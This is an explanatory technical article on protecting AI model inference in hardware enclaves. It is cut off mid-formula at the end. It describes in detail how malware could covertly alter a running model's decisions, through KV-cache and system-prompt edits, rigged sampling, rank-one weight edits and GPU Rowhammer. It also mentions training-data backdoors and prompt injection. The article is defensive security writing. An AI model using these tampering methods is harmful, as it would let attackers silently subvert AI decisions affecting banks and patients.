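# Running high-stakes AI reasoning inside a secure enclave to protect it from tampering by malware

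## What is being protected, and from whom?

A secure enclave is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from all other software, including the operating system. People use enclaves to run programs on computers they do not fully trust. The isolation is meant to stop the rest of the machine from reading or changing a program while it runs, and the hardware can sign a statement that identifies the program to a remote party. Phones keep fingerprint data and payment keys in enclaves, and cloud companies rent out servers that have them. There is good reason to try running an AI system in an enclave when its conclusions are used to move money or control equipment, because malware with enough control of an ordinary computer can change a model's conclusions without changing any files.

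The industry calls this field confidential computing. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) distinguishes three states of data: in transit across a network, at rest on a disk, and in use in memory while a processor works on it. Encryption has long protected data in transit and at rest. Data in use is harder to protect because programs, including language models, normally have to decrypt data before they can compute with it.

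### The payment agent

Suppose a bank uses a language model, here called the payment agent, to approve or refuse large transfers. The agent runs on a rented server with one CPU, the general-purpose processor, and eight GPUs, which do most of the model's arithmetic. A customer asks to send four million euros and attaches an invoice. A few seconds later, the agent either orders the money released or refuses the request.

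Before any request arrives, the inference code (the program that runs the model) copies the weights from disk into GPU memory. The weights are the billions of numbers that store what the model learned in training. For each request, the inference code assembles a single text, starting with the system prompt, which contains the bank's rules. One rule might be that the agent must refuse any transfer to an account less than 30 days old unless two officers have signed. After the system prompt come the request, the invoice and the customer's record. The code splits this text into tokens, which are short pieces of words, and the GPUs process them. Intermediate results stay in memory as cached context so that the model does not have to reprocess the whole text for every new word.

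The model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the inference code turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

It then draws one token at random with those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. T is a setting called the temperature, and a low T makes it almost certain that the highest-scoring token is drawn. Most of the tokens form written reasoning about the case, and the last few form a tool call, a structured order such as "release payment" that ordinary software carries out.

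Suppose that at the decisive step the token for "refuse" scores 4, the token for "approve" scores 2, and no other token matters. At a sampling temperature of 1, the agent refuses with a probability of about 0.88. If someone adds 4 to the score for "approve", the agent approves with a probability of about 0.88, even though no file on the disk has changed. The decision also depends on the weights, the code, the system prompt, the documents, the cached context, the reasoning so far and the sampling settings. Experiments on real models have shown that small changes to the runtime state, which is what a running model holds in memory, can be enough to change its decision.

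### Integrity before secrecy

Information security has three goals. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read the data, integrity means that nobody has changed it without authorisation, and availability means that the system works when people need it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies these goals to AI and concludes that integrity gets too little attention. Companies already pay for availability because outages cost them revenue immediately. For confidentiality, the research organisation RAND has published a detailed framework for protecting model weights from theft. Developers have no comparable framework for protecting weights, training data and servers from tampering.

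The three goals differ greatly in importance for the payment agent. If a spy reads its memory, the bank has leaked customer data, which is serious, but the agent's decisions about transfers don't change. If the server goes down, transfers are delayed. If someone changes the computation, the bank pays out four million euros on an order that looks genuine, and it may never recover the money. Customers already worry about irrevocable decisions by AI agents, according to the Confidential Computing Consortium's *CCC response to NIST-2025-0035*, a submission to the US standards agency.

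The goals overlap. Integrity depends on secrecy when the secret is the key the agent uses to sign approvals, because anyone who copies that key can forge approvals without tampering with the model. The Confidential Computing Consortium expects attackers to target such keys as agents begin to pay for services themselves. Availability matters if the bank lets transfers through unchecked while the agent is offline, because an attacker can then avoid the check by switching the agent off. A sound design therefore holds every transfer until the agent is back.

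Integrity also has a narrow and a wide meaning, and enclaves protect it in the narrow sense. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) separates data integrity, which means that data has not been altered without authorisation, from system integrity, which means that a system performs its intended function free from manipulation. If an invoice contains a hidden sentence instructing the model to approve it and the model obeys, system integrity fails but data integrity is intact, because every byte arrived as the sender wrote it and the code ran as the bank installed it. *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (2025) draws a similar line between unauthorised modification and legitimate inputs designed to corrupt reasoning.

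### Who can rewrite whose memory

Processors give the programs they run different levels of privilege. *A Survey of Published Attacks on Intel SGX* (2020) describes these levels on x86 processors, which most servers use. Each level can do everything the level below it can, and more. Ordinary user programs, including the inference code, have the fewest rights. The kernel, the core of the operating system, ranks above them and allocates memory, manages devices and switches between programs. A hypervisor ranks above the kernel. It divides one physical machine into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system, and on a rented server it usually belongs to the cloud company.

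Firmware is the built-in software that starts the machine before any operating system loads. Part of it stays active afterwards in a mode that the kernel cannot inspect. Most servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer on the main board with its own network connection. Staff use it to remotely restart the server, reinstall its operating system or replace its firmware, even when the main processor is off.

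The higher ranks can read and rewrite the memory of the lower ones because they control how memory addresses are translated. A program refers to memory only by virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical locations using a page table that the kernel writes. Hostile code in the kernel can therefore look up where the payment agent's system prompt is stored, add an entry for that location to its own table, and read the bank's rules or replace one of them. A hypervisor keeps another set of tables beneath those of each virtual machine, which gives it the same power over the whole virtual machine, including its kernel. Firmware runs before the kernel and the hypervisor and can alter both as they load.

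An operating system normally has access to the memory of the programs it runs, because it has to move that memory to disk and back. A cloud company has similar access to its customers' virtual machines, because it has to move them between servers. Reshetova and Bilbao's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* says that the host traditionally has unlimited access to the data of its guests, the virtual machines. Extra security software on the same machine offers little protection. An integrity checker that reads memory through a hostile kernel can be given false data, and a decryption key stored in ordinary memory is as exposed as the data it protects.

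### Enclave, host and trusted computing base

An enclave protects a program from a suspect machine, even one where malware has hypervisor rights, which would normally give it access to the program's memory. *Virtualization Technologies and Cloud Security* (2018) calls this an "inverse sandbox", since an ordinary sandbox protects the machine from a suspect program. The hardware protects the enclave by checking memory accesses and, in most designs, by encrypting the enclave's memory. An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, can be a single process or an entire virtual machine. The Confidential Computing Consortium requires some assurance of three properties: outsiders cannot view the data in use, cannot add, remove or alter that data, and cannot do so to the code. Together, these properties let a user such as a bank trust the result of a computation as well as its secrecy.

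The host is everything on the machine outside the enclave, including the operating system, hypervisor, drivers and management software. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software whose failure would break the protection. For the payment agent on an ordinary rented server, it includes the inference code, the kernel, every driver, the hypervisor, the firmware, the management controller and the cloud company's administrators. An enclave reduces this to the processor, its security firmware and whatever the bank loads into the enclave. The GPUs need their own protection because their memory holds most of the weights and cached context.

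A smaller trusted computing base is useful even if the cloud company is honest. Reshetova and Bilbao exclude the host from it because the host offers so many places to attack, without assuming that it is malicious. But ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, judges that confidential computing cannot secure an entire system on its own, and that ensuring the integrity of the whole trusted computing base takes deep expertise. *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), from the industry's Confidential Computing Consortium, likewise treats the technology as a set of capabilities whose benefit grows with how thoroughly an organisation builds them into its servers, networks and programs.

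### Where the idea came from

Enclaves grew out of trusted computing, an industry effort that put a small security chip, the Trusted Platform Module, on computers' main boards from the early 2000s. The chip protects keys and records which software started the machine, but it cannot run arbitrary programs. Phone makers went further and built isolated areas for payments, fingerprints and copy-protected films. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which *Physical and Software Based Fault Injection Attacks Against TEEs in Mobile Devices* (2024) dates to 2013, brought enclaves to ordinary PC and server processors. Integrity was one of SGX's aims from the start, but the demand came mostly from companies that wanted secrecy. Studios wanted to keep decrypted films from device owners, and other companies wanted to keep data from their cloud providers.

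Around the same time, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) predicted that AI in critical roles would become a growing target for attackers. The paper drew on a 2015 conference and became the basis of an open letter with over 8,000 signatures. One defence it cited was SAFE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA to design hardware and software together to eliminate whole classes of exploitable flaws. Russell and colleagues suggested using such systems first in safety-critical applications, where the added security justifies the cost. They did not mention enclaves, which differ from SAFE in assuming that a break-in has already happened rather than trying to prevent it. Schmidt Sciences' *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (2025) came closer to the enclave approach, calling for reliable attestation of agents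 and for tools that detect and prevent tampering.

### Six attackers

How much an enclave helps depends on where the attacker stands. Six positions cover the cases that matter for the payment agent.

| Attacker | Position | Example against the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary malware | A program on the host with user rights | Reads the files its account can open and looks for a flaw that would give it more rights |
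| Malware with operating-system or hypervisor rights | The kernel or the layer that runs the virtual machines | Rewrites a rule in the system prompt while the agent runs |
| Firmware malware | The boot firmware or the management controller | Alters the operating system at every start and survives a reinstall |
| Person with physical access | The data centre | Attaches a device to the memory or to a port |
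| Hostile code inside the enclave | A library or model that the bank itself loaded | Approves transfers to one particular account |
| Text-only outsider | Anywhere, with no access to the machine | Hides an instruction in an invoice, an attack known as prompt injection |

Enclave designers are mainly concerned with privileged malware, which has the rights of the operating system, the hypervisor or the firmware. The Confidential Computing Consortium also includes basic physical attacks in its scope, such as chilling memory chips to read their contents or plugging a hostile device into a port. It excludes long, invasive attacks on the chip itself, tampering at the chip factory, and attacks on availability. The host allocates processor time and memory, so it can always stop an enclave from running by withholding them.

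According to the same analysis, chips vary a good deal in how well they protect against integrity attacks and against rollback (feeding an enclave an old but once valid copy of its data), and not all vendors count these attacks as in scope. Knowing that an agent runs in an enclave is therefore not enough to know how well the hardware protects the property the bank most needs.

Hostile material inside the enclave may be the more serious worry. Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data the main route to a compromised model and give other routes a lower priority. They cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. An enclave would protect a backdoored model from tampering just as it would a sound one. Banerjee and Aarne are concerned with the developer that trains a frontier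 model, but a bank that runs a finished model on a rented server takes on whatever the developer missed as well as the risks of the server.

### How likely is a compromised host?

There is no public count of servers with hostile code in the kernel or below. The nearest figures count software flaws, which rose steeply in 2026. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reported in mid-November that the bodies that number security flaws had recorded more than 100,000 since January, over twice the total for all of 2025. The figures come from the security firm VulnCheck, which attributes most of the discoveries to AI-assisted research. Google's researchers found that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google*). The rise extends to the operating systems that hosts run. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux,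 moved to a two-week update cycle in response, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026).

These totals overstate the danger. Part of the increase comes from GitHub and VulnCheck widening their cataloguing and adding old records, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*. Attackers also use very few of the flaws. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* reports that attackers exploit 1.3% of the flaws AI discovered, the same share as for other flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts roughly 200 flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of the year. That count held steady while the number of recorded flaws rose sharply.

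The more worrying trend is that attackers are exploiting flaws sooner. VulnCheck found that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. Some flaws are exploited much faster. An AI research agent found one in software from BeyondTrust, which sells tools for remote access and administrator accounts, and US federal cyber defenders drew attention to it in February 2026. Greig reports that one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure and five more groups within a week. Attacks can also follow the release of a patch, as with a flaw in Node.js and .NET, two widely used foundations for server software, where Claessens (2026), in *Node2Shell*, reported attacks in October after fixes were out.

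Any one well-kept server is probably unlikely to be taken over in a given month, and a cloud company's hypervisor is harder to attack than a customer's own operating system. But a bank that runs a payment agent for years, with millions of euros behind each approval, should still plan for a takeover. Attackers usually get in through a modest entry point. In the BeyondTrust attacks, they then escalated their privileges, which is how ordinary malware gains the rights of the system around it. An intruder with kernel rights can read and change an unprotected agent's system prompt, cached context and sampling settings.

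## How can malware change what a running model concludes?

Malware that controls a server can change a model's conclusions by rewriting the model's data in memory, or it can rewrite only the answer. The usual checks run too early to catch either change. Before the payment agent starts, the bank can compute a hash of the weights file, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes, and compare it with the hash the developer published. The inference code then copies the weights into GPU memory, and from then on the agent's decisions depend on that copy rather than the file.

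The security firm Eclypsium describes an "integrity gap" between the file that someone checked and the running state that produces the answers. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes the firm's report, which lists weights, system prompts and adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model for a particular task) among the things an attacker can alter after the model is loaded. According to the same report, as described in Geller's *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (2026), software, firmware, memory controllers, management processors and attached devices all have some control over the running state.

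### From the system prompt to the payment order

The system prompt is easy to change because it is ordinary text in the server's main memory, where the inference code, the kernel and the hypervisor can all write to it. Deleting one character turns the bank's 30-day rule into a 3-day rule, and the agent then applies the wrong rule. However, inference programs often process the system prompt once and reuse the cached result for later requests, so a change to the text has no effect until the program processes the prompt again.

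A change to the cached context takes effect at once. For every token processed so far, each layer of the model keeps two lists of numbers in GPU memory, a key k and a value v. To produce the next token, the layer computes a third list, the query q, compares it with all the stored keys, and takes a weighted average of the values. The weight of token j is

a_j = exp(q·k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q·k_m / √d)

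where d is the length of a key. Suppose that one token carries the 30-day rule and its comparison score, q·k / √d, is 3, while twenty other tokens score 0. The rule then receives about half of the total weight. If malware alters the key so that the score falls to −3, the rule receives about 0.25%. The system prompt still contains the rule, and so does any log of the prompt, but the rule has almost no effect on the answer. Real models spread a rule over many tokens and layers, so an attacker would have to alter many keys, or replace the whole cache with one computed from a different prompt. Either change requires write access to GPU memory. The inference process has that access, and so does the GPU driver in the kernel.

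Many agents also store notes between requests, such as a list of recipients that a bank officer has already checked. These notes are usually kept in a file or database, where ordinary malware can change them without kernel rights if its account has write access. A false note that an officer has confirmed a recipient survives a restart and affects every later decision that relies on it. An attacker could also restore an old copy from before the bank marked a recipient as suspicious. A fixed reference hash can't distinguish either attack from a legitimate update, because the notes change every day.

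The sampling settings are a few numbers in main memory, where the inference process and any software with higher privileges can change them. In the earlier example, raising the temperature from 1 to 10 increases the probability of approval from about 0.12 to 0.45. In a real model with a large vocabulary, it would also turn the text into nonsense unless the attacker raised the temperature only at the decisive token.

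An attacker who controls the random numbers used to choose tokens can make the inference code pick "approve" every time, even though the model computed the correct probabilities. A log of the model's scores would look normal. The bank can prevent this by having the code always take the highest-scoring token, but only as long as nobody alters the code.

Finally, an attacker can change the model's output after the model has finished. The model's order to release or refuse a payment is a short piece of text that passes through the inference program, the kernel and the network card on its way to the bank's payment software. Encrypting the connection protects the order once it reaches the network, but malware in the kernel can change it before it is encrypted. The attacker needs no knowledge of language models to replace "refuse" with "release payment" or to swap one account number for another.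 This is probably the easiest attack on an unprotected agent. However, the agent's written reasoning will still support a refusal, so a bank that compares it with the order could notice the contradiction unless the attacker rewrites the reasoning too.

### The Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstration

Altering the weights avoids this contradiction, because the model can then produce reasoning that supports the wrong conclusion. Eclypsium published a demonstration of such an attack on 29 October 2026, and CNN reported it the same day in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026). Eclypsium worked with NVIDIA, the dominant maker of GPUs for AI. Garland (2026) writes in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, on Eclypsium's own site, that the two companies set out to show how compromised infrastructure could affect a model and its reasoning without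 being detected by traditional security controls.

The researchers remotely altered a model's weights, and the model's estimate of the probability that China would invade Taiwan rose considerably. In another case, a tampered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking medical care immediately. The attack takes less than a minute and users notice nothing, according to *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the research.

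Both answers are dangerous partly because they look normal. A reader of the Taiwan estimate has no correct figure to compare it with, and a patient has no reason to suspect that the same model would have given different advice a minute earlier. Eclypsium's report, quoted by Geller, warns that a subtle change could also bias a model that writes software toward "weakening certificate validation", which would make programs accept forged proofs of identity.

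The attack has demanding preconditions. *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish summary of CNN's article, explains that the attacker must first gain access to either the server's management controller or the data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor. Someone must also have switched off the relevant security settings. An attacker who controls the DPU can then read and change code and data in the server's memory. Devices such as network cards can generally do this without involving the main processor, because they normally copy data directly into memory.

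An NVIDIA spokesperson told CNN that the industry already knew of such hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory-access protections effectively block this attack path. Eclypsium answers that these protections work only as well as operators configure and use them. It also says the attack could work on hardware other than NVIDIA's.

NVIDIA helped with the demonstration and does not deny that it worked, and Eclypsium accepts that the right settings would have stopped it. The remaining dispute is over how often real servers have those settings. The standard protection against hostile devices is the IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of memory each device can reach. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, notes that it is disabled by default in a server's built-in settings. Cloud companies normally enable it when they assign devices to virtual machines, but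 a bank that rents a server does not control this setting and has no easy way to check it.

NVIDIA's reply also leaves out the more common danger, malware that already has kernel or hypervisor rights. An IOMMU offers no protection against it because the kernel or hypervisor sets the IOMMU's restrictions on devices. Geller reports that the easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers, and an attacker there does not need the DPU.

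Eclypsium sells products that check servers' hardware and firmware, so it has a commercial interest in raising alarm about such attacks. But two independent hardware-security specialists reviewed the findings at CNN's request and judged them credible. Eclypsium also briefed the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The demonstration is good evidence that an attacker with deep access to a badly configured server can steer a model's answers, but it provides little evidence of how many servers are badly configured.

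### Changing one answer and leaving the rest

An attacker who wants the payment agent to approve transfers to one account needs the agent to behave normally in every other case. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced a method for edits this narrow, called rank-one model editing (ROME), which changes a single weight matrix in one of the model's middle layers.

A weight matrix W turns an input x, a list of numbers that represents the text so far, into an output Wx. The edit adds a small term to the matrix:

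W′ = W + u vᵀ

Here u and v are two lists of numbers, and u vᵀ is the table of all their products. Mathematicians call such a table a rank-one matrix, which gives the method its name. The edited layer computes

W′x = Wx + u (v·x)

The edit adds u, multiplied by the number v·x, to the old output. If the attacker chooses v so that v·x is close to 1 when the text is about one subject and close to 0 otherwise, the edit changes the output for that subject and almost nothing else. The list u determines the change. For a matrix of 4,096 by 16,384 weights, u and v together contain only 20,480 numbers, although adding their product slightly changes most of the matrix's 67 million entries.

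Suppose, for simplicity, that later layers pass the added term straight on to the payment agent's scores from the earlier example. Suppose also that v·x is 1 for transfers to the attacker's account and 0.02 for all others, and that u adds 4 to the score for "approve". The probability of approval then rises from 0.12 to 0.88 for the attacker's account, but only from 0.12 to 0.13 for any other account in the same situation. Ordinary testing would hardly reveal the smaller change.

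In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) edited a running model's weights in GPU memory. Both work for Stealthium, a company that sells GPU monitoring. They used a small language model that could answer a handful of questions, loaded from a file on disk. They ran the same command with the same question twice and got answers with fundamentally different meanings, although the file was identical in both runs. In the second run, a malicious software library inside the inference program had rewritten the weights after the program loaded them.

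A small model with a few memorised answers is much easier to edit cleanly than a frontier model that reasons at length, so the experiment does not show that an attacker could reliably steer a real payment agent this way. But the edit required little access, since the library ran with the rights of the inference program and never touched the kernel. An attacker could get such a library onto the server by taking over the host or by hiding it in a package the bank installs.

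### Flipping bits in GPU memory

A different kind of attack alters weights that the attacker has no permission to write to. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge and arrange the bits in rows. If a program accesses one row very rapidly, the electrical disturbance can drain charge from neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. This technique, called Rowhammer, exploits a physical weakness of the chips, so the attacking program accesses only memory it is permitted to use.

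Researchers discovered Rowhammer in the main memory of ordinary computers more than a decade ago. GPUs seemed harder to attack because their memory may contain undisclosed defences and recharges its cells more often, every 32 milliseconds or less, which leaves less time to cause a bit flip. *GPUHammer* (2025) overcame these obstacles on the NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU that uses GDDR6 memory and that cloud companies also rent out. The researchers used the flips to corrupt well-chosen weights in AI models, cutting one model's accuracy from 80% to less than 1%, according to Eclypsium's *GPUHammer Vulnerability*.

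The way computers store numbers explains how so few changes can do so much harm. A common 16-bit format uses one bit for the sign s, five for an exponent e and ten for a fraction f, and the value is

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f / 1024)

The weight 0.5 has the exponent bits 01110, which is 14, so its value is 2^(−1). Flipping the first of these bits gives 11110, which is 30, and the value becomes 2^15, or 32,768, which is 65,536 times the original. Most weights in a language model are smaller than 1, so every sum that includes the corrupted weight now depends almost entirely on it, and the error spreads through all the later layers. Flipping the last bit of the fraction would change 0.5 to about 0.5005, with no noticeable effect. Many language models use another 16-bit format, bfloat16, which has eight exponent bits, and flipping the first of them turns 0.5 into roughly 1.7 × 10^38.

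This kind of damage is crude. A payment agent with one enormous weight would probably produce gibberish instead of a valid order to release money. The bank would notice quickly, and if it held all transfers while the agent was down, the attacker would only have delayed them. But bit flips can also have more targeted effects. *GPUBreach* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers used them to jailbreak language models, making the models answer requests they had been trained to refuse.

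*GPUBreach* uses Rowhammer to gain higher privileges on the GPU. The researchers worked out where an RTX A6000 stores its page tables, which work like those of a CPU, and used bit flips to corrupt them. A GPU program with the resulting privileges can read or change the memory of any other program on the same GPU, including cryptographic keys and model weights. The attacker could then make a precise change to the weights, such as a rank-one edit, instead of being limited to whichever bits happen to flip.

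Two other teams, working independently, extended the attack from the GPU to the whole server. Schneier reports that they used bit flips on two cards from NVIDIA's 2020 Ampere generation to take full control of the CPU's memory, and through it the host. Their attacks work only if the IOMMU is disabled. If the payment agent runs on a vulnerable server, ordinary malware with permission to run GPU programs could gain the operating system's powers without finding a flaw in it.

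NVIDIA's main recommendation against Rowhammer has been to switch on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores check bits with each block of data. A typical scheme corrects one wrong bit per block and detects two. This was a reasonable defence while GPU attacks produced few bit flips. An attack on ordinary computer memory, Blacksmith, had caused up to 550,000 flips per gigabyte, and early GPU attacks caused orders of magnitude fewer. *GPUThor* (2026) closed much of that gap by using irregular access patterns, which caused up to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier GPU attacks. With so many flips, it is more likely that several fall in the same block, which can exceed what ECC can correct. *GPUThor* concludes that ECC does not make GPUs secure against Rowhammer.

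All these attacks target GDDR memory. The large GPUs that run frontier models mostly use high-bandwidth memory, which is built differently, so the results may not apply to a server like the bank's. But in little more than a year, GPU Rowhammer attacks advanced from ruining a model's accuracy to taking over the host and defeating the recommended defence.

### Why hashes and antivirus tools miss the changes

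A file hash cannot detect any of these attacks, because the file never changes. The bank could instead hash the weights in GPU memory, which stay constant while the model runs and so have a correct reference value. But reading hundreds of gigabytes takes time, and an attacker who can alter the weights in under a minute can also restore them after the decision. A compromised kernel can also falsify the result, as it can for any other check on the host. The cached context has no fixed reference value, because it changes with every token.

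Antivirus programs and similar security tools look for suspicious behaviour by programs on the CPU, such as opening files, starting other programs or contacting unknown servers. Stojaczyk and Tinoco point out that a rank-one edit in GPU memory involves none of these. The malicious library sends the GPU a few extra batches of arithmetic that look much like the arithmetic the model already performs. Rowhammer is also hard for these tools to detect, because the attacking program never writes to the victim's memory. A hostile DPU can bypass them completely, because it can write to memory without involving any program on the CPU.

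If crude damage makes the agent's accuracy collapse, a short list of test cases with known answers will expose the problem within minutes. The same tests will miss an edit that affects only transfers to one account, unless one of them involves that account.

Stealthium's product includes a sensor that links each GPU request to the code that issued it, so an unfamiliar library that starts changing weights should stand out. The company is also researching ways to detect the weight changes directly. The sensor may well catch a malicious library with ordinary rights, but it is much less likely to catch malware in the kernel, which can switch the sensor off.

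## How does an enclave keep other software out?

The processor itself carries out an enclave's checks and applies them to all software on the machine, including the kernel and the hypervisor, so malware can't switch them off as it could a monitoring tool. Costan and Devadas's *Intel SGX Explained* describes the situation such designs are meant to handle, a computer on which all the privileged software may be malicious. The hypervisor still decides when the payment agent runs and how much memory it gets, but it can't choose what that memory contains.

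AMD's SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) turns a whole virtual machine into an enclave. AMD has built it into its server processors since early 2021, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google offer it in their clouds, according to *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*.

### A hypervisor tries to overwrite the bank's rules

Processors manage memory in pages, usually of 4,096 bytes. Suppose one page contains the agent's 30-day rule. When the inference code reads the rule, the processor translates the address twice. It first uses the virtual machine's own page table to find a "guest physical" address, which would be the real location if the virtual machine had the computer to itself. It then uses the hypervisor's table to turn that into an actual location in the memory chips. If the rule is on guest page 500, the hypervisor's table might map that page to physical page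 9,000.

On an ordinary server, a hostile hypervisor could write to physical page 9,000. SEV-SNP adds a reverse map table with one entry for every physical page that virtual machines may use. Each entry records the page's owner and, if the owner is a virtual machine, the guest address at which the page must appear (AMD, 2020). The entry for page 9,000 lists the agent's virtual machine and guest page 500. Each entry takes 16 bytes, so the table for a server with 1 TB of memory takes up about 4 GB.

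Malware in the hypervisor now tries to change "30 days" to "3 days":

1. The malware adds physical page 9,000 to the hypervisor's own page table, marks it as writable and issues the write.
2. The processor translates the address as usual and arrives at physical page 9,000.
3. Before it carries out the write, the processor looks up page 9,000 in the reverse map table. The owner is the agent's virtual machine, but the write comes from the hypervisor.
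4. The processor blocks the write and raises a page fault, an error that the hypervisor's own code has to handle. The rule still says 30 days.

The malware can't get around this by editing the reverse map table, because software can't write to the table directly. Only special instructions and the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, can change an entry. The table is vulnerable while it is being created, before its own entries protect it, and *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) demonstrates an attack at that stage.

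The ownership check does not apply to the hypervisor's reads, but they return only encrypted bytes. The Secure Processor generates a separate key for each virtual machine and never reveals it to the hypervisor. The ownership check does apply to devices. The IOMMU consults the same table before allowing a device to access memory, so a hostile network card like the one in Eclypsium's demonstration could not write to this page.

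### Swapping the page instead

The malware still controls the second translation table, so it can try to redirect the agent's reads to another page. It uses the RMPUPDATE instruction to assign physical page 9,500 to the agent's virtual machine at guest page 500. The processor allows this because a hypervisor must be able to give memory to virtual machines. The malware then changes the table so that guest page 500 leads to physical page 9,500.

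But RMPUPDATE always marks the page as not validated, and only the virtual machine can validate it, with another instruction, PVALIDATE. When the agent next reads its rule, the processor finds that the page is not validated and raises an exception inside the virtual machine. The virtual machine's kernel had already validated guest page 500, so the exception can only mean that the hypervisor has since changed the physical page behind it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) recommends that the virtual machine shut down at this point.

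The same rule defeats a replay by software. Suppose the malware copied an encrypted page of the agent's notes when they still listed a certain recipient as safe. If it could put the copy back in the same place, the processor would decrypt it. But the malware would first have to take the page away from the virtual machine to write to it, and RMPUPDATE would clear the validation mark when the malware gave the page back. If the hypervisor moves a page to disk to free memory, the Secure Processor stores a cryptographic tag with it and checks the tag when the page returns.

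AMD's resulting guarantee is that if a virtual machine can read a private page, it must always read the value it last wrote there. This depends partly on the virtual machine's own kernel. If that kernel validated guest page 500 a second time instead of shutting down, the hypervisor could switch it between the two physical pages at any time.

The processor also has to protect its registers, the small stores that hold the numbers it is working on. When the hypervisor interrupts the virtual machine, the processor encrypts the registers and saves them where the hypervisor can't change them. One optional protection limits the interrupts that the hypervisor can send, and another checks the information it provides to the virtual machine about the processor's features. If the hypervisor gave a false size for a storage area, for instance, the kernel could reserve too little memory and overwrite its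 own data.

### How the other designs differ

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) also isolate a whole virtual machine. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* describes a module that sits between the hypervisor and the virtual machine. Intel writes and signs the module, which runs in a processor mode that the hypervisor can't enter. The module manages the second translation table for private memory, and the hypervisor has to ask it for changes, whereas SEV-SNP lets the hypervisor write the table and then checks the result.

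When the malware tries to overwrite the rule, the write succeeds and destroys part of it, because Intel's server processors do not check ownership when software writes a full 64-byte line of memory (Intel, 2026). But each line has an ownership mark, and a write from outside the enclave clears it. When the agent next reads the line, the processor detects the missing mark and returns a fixed pattern and an error signal instead of the data. The malware can therefore crash the agent, but it can't make the agent read a 3-day rule.

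Intel's older SGX isolates part of a single program. The kernel still writes the page tables, but the processor keeps a separate map of enclave pages that records each page's owner and access rights. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Software Guard eXtensions (SGX)*, this map can only add to the restrictions in the kernel's tables, so the kernel can't use its tables to grant itself access.

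Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) calls a protected virtual machine a realm. A hardware table assigns every page of memory to one of four "worlds", and the processor stops the ordinary world, where the hypervisor runs, from accessing realm pages. A small piece of firmware, the Realm Management Monitor, controls the realms' address translation and keeps them separate, much as the TDX module does on Intel processors.

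Amazon's Nitro Enclaves rely on Amazon's hypervisor to keep other software out. The hypervisor takes processor cores and memory from a customer's virtual machine and uses them to create a second one, with no disk, no network and only a local connection to the first. This protects the bank from malware in its own operating system and from its own administrators, but the bank has to trust the hypervisor. If malware took over the hypervisor, nothing in this design would block the write to page 9,000.

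| Design | What it isolates | Whom the bank must trust, besides its own code |
|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | AMD, for the chip and the Secure Processor's firmware |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | Intel, for the chip and the TDX module |
| Intel SGX | Part of one program | Intel, for the chip and its internal code |
| Arm CCA | A virtual machine | The chip's maker and the suppliers of its most privileged firmware |
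| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A virtual machine split off from the customer's own | Amazon, for the hypervisor and the hardware |

SEV-SNP, TDX and CCA share a similar overall structure, and Asad and colleagues write that they differ mostly in naming and in details of the firmware interface. Nitro Enclaves differ from all three in a way that is fundamental for a bank that fears a compromised hypervisor.

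### Access control, encryption and freshness

Enclaves combine three separate protections, which vendors often describe together as "encrypted memory". The ownership check on page 9,000 is access control, which decides which software may touch which page. It works inside the processor, where the data is unencrypted, and depends little on encryption. SGX, for example, encrypts all the enclaves on a machine with the same key and relies on access checks to keep them apart (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021, *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*).

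Memory encryption protects data after it leaves the processor chip. The memory controller encrypts each block on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back, so a thief who removes the chips gets only ciphertext. Current server processors mostly use a method called AES-XTS, in which the ciphertext C of a 16-byte block depends on three things, the key K, the block's address a and its content P:

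C = E(K, a, P)

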